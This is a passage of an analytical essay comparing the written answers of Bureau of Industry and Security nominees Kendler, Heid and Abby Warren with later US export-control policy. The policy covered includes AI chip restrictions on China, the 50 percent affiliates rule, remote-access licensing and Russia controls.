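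He was firmer on remote access. A Chinese company that cannot import an American chip or design program may be able to rent time on a computer in another country over the internet. Controls on shipments alone do not stop this, because nothing physical enters China. Warren asked whether the controls should prohibit a Chinese company from logging into a computer in the United States to use software that it could not legally import. Heid promised to work to ensure that China did not get controlled technology "either through direct imports or remotely", whereas Kessler had promised only a review. The problem was still unresolved in November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

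### Commitments and evasions

Heid's written replies to Warren appear to be the only ones made public. In a few of them, he made clear commitments. He answered "Yes" when she asked for timely and comprehensive responses to chairs and ranking members who request licensing information they are entitled to. He also agreed to use the Defense Production Act, which lets BIS survey companies about weak points in their supply chains. Kessler had said only that he would consider such surveys.

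Warren asked Heid for a "rigorous and objective review" of licence applications from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, one that weighed the commercial rewards against the risks to American leadership. Heid again answered "Yes". He could have kept this promise while approving or refusing nearly all the applications, because it covered only how he would review them.

Heid gave his firmest answer when Warren asked whether there were any circumstances in which he would consider removing a company from the Entity List, or relaxing controls on a technology like semiconductors, at Xi Jinping's request. He wrote "No". But he did not rule out relaxing a control if Trump ordered it as part of a trade deal with China. In his answer on Russia, he said BIS should use export controls in line with the President's foreign policy.

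Heid avoided questions on several other subjects. Warren asked him to keep a requirement that American companies have half their computing infrastructure in the United States. The requirement she described was broader than the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied only to American companies with the worldwide data-centre authorisation. Heid replied that Trump was committed to leading in AI and to strong domestic computing capacity. In July 2025, the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a request by Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, that the administration reinstate parts of the rule.

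Warren also asked whether BIS needed more technical experts and whether possible staff cuts worried him. Heid said the bureau should have adequate resources and that he would work with Congress to provide them, but he didn't mention technical experts or staff cuts. The omission is significant because a bureau that often updates its rules needs people who understand the technology and can write the rules.

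Warren asked Heid how he would deal with industry influence at BIS. He wrote that national security must come first and that he and his staff would prioritise it. When she asked whether he would treat people seeking to influence BIS the same whether or not they had given money to the Trump campaign or related family interests, he repeated the same two sentences. Kessler, also a Trump nominee, had answered "Yes" to that question. Asked to accept no pay from companies that BIS regulates for at least four years after leaving, Heid promised to follow the applicable ethics rules, much as Kessler had.

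### The committee vote

At the hearing, Warren objected that the three Treasury and Commerce nominees deserved their own session. The committee released Heid's written answers on May 5 and voted the next day. Chairman Tim Scott said Heid had the background and expertise to maintain America's "technological overmatch" over competitors like China. The committee approved him 13 to 11 along party lines, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls*.

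Warren criticised Heid for refusing to rule out lifting the export controls aimed at Russia's war machine. She had asked him when it would be appropriate to relax controls on Russia, and whether he agreed that lifting the US arms embargo would be wrong while Russia threatened Ukraine, American troops and neighbouring countries. Heid replied that export controls are one of many foreign policy tools and that BIS should use them "consistent with the foreign policy set forth by the President". Warren was right that he did not rule out lifting the controls, but he did not argue for it either. Kessler had been just as noncommittal when she asked him the same thing.

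Russia alone probably does not explain the party-line vote. On the same day, the committee approved John Hurley, the nominee for a senior Treasury sanctions post, by 14 to 10, although Warren had criticised him for refusing to say that Russia started the war (Export Compliance Daily, *Treasury Undersecretary Nominee Advances, Plans Review of Sanctions Listings*, 2025). The vote also does not show that Democrats opposed Heid's aims on China, since Warren pressed him to go further in many of her written questions. Heid's nomination reached the Senate's calendar (congress.wiki, *PN25-17*), but Trump withdrew it before the full Senate voted.

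## Where the nominees differed and what policy did next

The Banking Committee scheduled its vote on Kendler's nomination for October 5, 2021, two weeks after the hearing, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Executive Session* (2021). The full Senate confirmed her, and she was in office by January 2022. Trump sent Heid's nomination to the Senate on February 11, 2025, and withdrew it that September, according to the White House's *Nominations Sent to the Senate*. No one appears to have been confirmed to the post since Kendler resigned.

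Readers can compare Kendler's answers with what BIS did while she was there, although she was one of several officials and worked under Estevez. Heid never held the post, so he has no record in it to compare with his answers, but readers can still assess his arguments against later events.

### Why Trump withdrew Heid

Reuters reported that the withdrawal raised questions about whether Trump was taking a softer approach to Beijing. Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology and national security at the State Department until that summer, called the withdrawal "very concerning" and feared that the administration would further weaken restrictions on advanced technology. Neither the White House nor Heid, who was then on the National Security Council staff, responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

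McGuire had some reason to worry, because in July the administration had reversed an April decision to restrict sales to China of AI chips such as Nvidia's H20. But on September 30, less than four weeks after the withdrawal, BIS published a 50 percent rule, which was Heid's most concrete proposal and one he had called a "simple fix". That timing is odd if Trump dropped Heid for being too tough on China. BIS's suspension of the rule in November fits McGuire's reading better. The withdrawal may also have had nothing to do with China.

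### Acting before allies agree

Kendler wanted BIS to try for joint controls and act alone only if that failed. Heid was ready to act alone against a serious threat and then press allies to match. The main chip controls of Kendler's time in office followed the sequence Heid described. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips to China, before the other main suppliers of that equipment had adopted similar rules. The Netherlands and Japan introduced controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, and BIS amended its own in October 2023.

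Kendler defended the controls before the Banking Committee on July 25, 2024. In the transcript, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she said they aimed to impede China's development of AI for advanced weapons, malicious cyber activity and other military and intelligence uses. She described the Dutch and Japanese controls as comparable to "what we picked up last October in our amended controls". Her wording suggests that the 2023 amendments partly aligned American rules with the allies', so each side may have influenced the other.

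She still argued for coordinating with allies and other supplier countries. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quoted her warning that the United States might be "damming half the river" if it imposed controls without them.

The chip controls support Heid's view that allies may follow once the United States has acted. But they are a favourable case, because few countries make the most advanced chipmaking tools. Washington mainly had to persuade the governments of the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Japan, home of Tokyo Electron. Even then the result was incomplete, and Senator Chris Van Hollen told Kendler that the work with those two companies might not have brought the progress the government expected. He asked when BIS would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to secure cooperation. Kendler said BIS had increasingly used the rule but called it "a heavy measure", and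 offered to discuss with him when it might be appropriate.

This sequence does not show whether the allies would have agreed to the same controls if BIS had waited. It also does not show that Kendler had changed her mind, because her 2021 answers allowed unilateral controls where no effective joint control was available, and officials could have judged in 2022 that none was. She also told the committee that Commerce set licensing policy together with Defense, Energy and State, so the decision to go first was not hers alone.

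BIS's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine came closer to the order Kendler had preferred. In July 2022, Chairman Brown told the Senate Banking Committee that BIS had issued 12 new rules since the invasion and that exports to Russia from countries imposing sanctions had fallen by 60 percent. By 2024 the coalition had 38 partners besides the United States. But the war in Europe gave allies a shared reason to move quickly that they did not have with China's chip industry. The 60 percent figure also excludes goods that reached Russia through countries outside the coalition. Kendler said in 2024 that BIS and its partners were working with such countries to stop diversion.

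At the 2024 hearing, Senator Tim Scott said the Commerce Department had revoked more than $71 million in export licences held by a South Carolina firearms company, and that buyers such as Ecuador's police had turned to Brazil, the Czech Republic and China. Kendler replied that BIS's presumption of denial covered only non-government buyers in 36 high-risk countries, so it should not have blocked sales to the police. The refusals that Scott read aloud cited State Department rules rather than BIS's. Still, many countries sell firearms, so ECRA's caution about unilateral controls applies more to firearms than to advanced chipmaking tools.

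Scott also cited a New York Federal Reserve study that he said found the administration's chip controls had caused $130 billion in losses across the industry. Losses that large would be relevant to Toomey's 2021 warning about research moving offshore, but they would not by themselves show that any research had moved.

### Smugglers and subsidiaries

Senator John Kennedy pressed Kendler on whether the chip controls were working. He said *The Wall Street Journal* had identified at least 70 distributors selling restricted Nvidia chips to China, some of them offering whole servers at about $300,000 each. He also cited a median estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that 12,500 AI chips had already been sold there. Kendler said she could not speak to the estimate, but that BIS would add such sellers to the Entity List and enforcement staff would investigate.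 She also told him that illicit procurement networks spring up when controls are effective.

Kendler's answer described the method Heid later criticised, which was to find a company, list it, then look for the next one. But his 50 percent rule would have missed any of the distributors Kennedy mentioned that were independent resellers.

Kendler attributed some of BIS's difficulties to its budget, which she said had barely kept up with inflation for about a decade. She said the bureau needed roughly $100 million to replace antiquated computer systems. Those systems had also delayed the answers to Congress that she had promised in 2021 to "work diligently" to provide. Kennedy said BIS needed "people that talk to each other", not more money. Better data would probably help with tracing subsidiaries in particular.

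The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its 50 percent rule too soon to learn much about it. According to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), BIS published the rule on September 30, 2025, and suspended it for a year on November 10, after trade talks with China. Just before the year ended, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. So in December 2026, as when Heid testified, a Chinese company's place on the Entity List did not extend to its Malaysian subsidiary.

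BIS's notice gave no reason for the extension, but it was probably the trade talks. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) tied the extension to the truce between the two governments. On the day the first suspension was due to end, China's commerce ministry said it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American entities, imposed in April 2025, for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that the ministry said this was part of implementing what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks. Each government had therefore suspended a restriction until about the same date in January.

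This makes the 50 percent rule look more like something Washington can offer to suspend than a permanent repair to the Entity List. Heid was right that BIS could write the rule quickly, but BIS could suspend it just as quickly because ECRA exempts such changes from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. An exporter that dropped its ownership checks in November 2025 might need them again in January 2027, while one that kept them has been paying for checks the rule does not currently require.

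The rule was also in effect for only about six weeks, which is too short to show whether it reduced evasion, because a parent company might take longer to sell down its stake in a subsidiary or hide it behind other owners. When BIS extended the suspension, it had not yet considered the public comments on the original rule, and said it would do so in future rulemaking.

Heid had ruled out relaxing controls at Xi Jinping's request, but not on Trump's orders as part of a deal, which is how the suspension came about. As assistant secretary, he might have argued against it. But he had also written that BIS should use export controls in line with the President's foreign policy, and by that standard he would have had to accept the decision.

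### AI chips for the rest of the world

The nominees' testimony does not clearly show whether they differed on worldwide AI chip controls. Kendler did not discuss the subject in her written answers in 2021, and Heid never said whether he would keep the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but when Heid's nomination ended in September, Freifeld still described the rescission as a plan.

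The Commerce Department then drafted another worldwide rule, which would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, but withdrew the draft on March 13, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An administration official said any discussions of it had been preliminary. The draft shows that at least some officials under Trump saw a case for global licensing, even though Republican senators had attacked Biden's version. If chips can go to any country and then on to China, a rule that covers only some countries leaves other routes open. The withdrawal does not show whether officials rejected that reasoning or objected to the burden on exporters and foreign buyers.

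In November 2026 BIS adopted a narrower rule. According to Morrison Foerster, it took effect on November 19, restored earlier licence requirements for advanced chips going to three groups of countries, including those under a US arms embargo, and added five other countries. The five include Malaysia and Singapore, which Senator Banks had named when he asked Heid about DeepSeek. The rule addresses much of Ricketts's complaint about slow licensing under the Diffusion Rule. But smugglers can move to a country that BIS has not named, and BIS would then have to amend the rule, so Heid's argument for frequent updates applies well here.

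The same rule's licence requirement for data centres serving Chinese companies carried out part of what Heid had promised on remote access. The rule treats a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese group cannot escape the restriction by renting the computers through a Malaysian subsidiary. BIS had applied a version of Heid's reasoning about subsidiaries to rented computing power while keeping the 50 percent rule suspended. The data-centre test depends on where the parent is based and the 50 percent test on whether an owner is on the Entity List, but both stop a company from avoiding a control by setting up a new subsidiary.

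In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so neither credit nor blame for it belongs to an Assistant Secretary for Export Administration. Heid had been on the council's staff in September 2025, but that was more than a year earlier and is little evidence of who drafted the text.

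The administration loosened restrictions on direct sales to China. It reversed the H20 decision in July 2025, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Toomey's 2021 argument about foreign competition would favour such sales, since Chinese companies that can buy American chips have less reason to fund replacements. The argument is weaker if China intends to replace American chips anyway, because the sales then add to its computing power in the meantime without keeping it dependent for long. Heid had described China as pursuing that kind of self-reliance, and wanted a review whenever it gained critical technology, even legally. His testimony therefore supported keeping the April restriction on the H20 more than lifting it, though he had made no promise about the chip.

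### The next nominee

In *Opening Statement of Abby Warren* (2026), Abby Warren, then the Commerce Department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology, told the Banking Committee on July 23, 2026, that the export-control system should be "effective, adaptable, and grounded in close coordination with our allies and partners". Her call for adaptability resembles Heid's testimony and her emphasis on allies resembles Kendler's, but her answers to senators were closer to Kendler's. Asked how she would keep advanced chips from China, she said "I go back to the statute", according to the Indian news agency IANS. She said the government should impose controls where there were significant national security concerns, while considering the controls' economic impact.

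Heid had told the committee that the United States had been "too slow" to update its controls. Abby Warren said her understanding was that "there are strong controls in place", though she promised to keep reviewing them as technology changed. Less than four months later, BIS issued the remote-access rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around those controls.

Abby Warren was as guarded as her predecessors on specific cases. Senator Jack Reed asked about reports that Chinese-owned companies had imported advanced Nvidia and AMD chips before the government closed an alleged loophole. She replied that she was "not aware of any such loophole" and promised to review the rules and work with enforcement officials. Van Hollen asked about the recent easing of restrictions on the United Arab Emirates. Career officials had reportedly worried about links between the technology company G42 and China,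 but Warren said she was not aware of specific concerns. Kendler said in 2021 that she had not worked at BIS since ECRA passed. Warren was already one of the department's senior lawyers on AI, so her caution is harder to attribute to being an outsider.

Her nomination appears to have still been pending in early December 2026. On December 3 the Senate voted 51 to 36 to limit debate on a resolution to consider a group of nominations together, according to Yeas & Nays' *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session* (2026). That vote did not confirm anyone, and it is unclear whether the group includes her.
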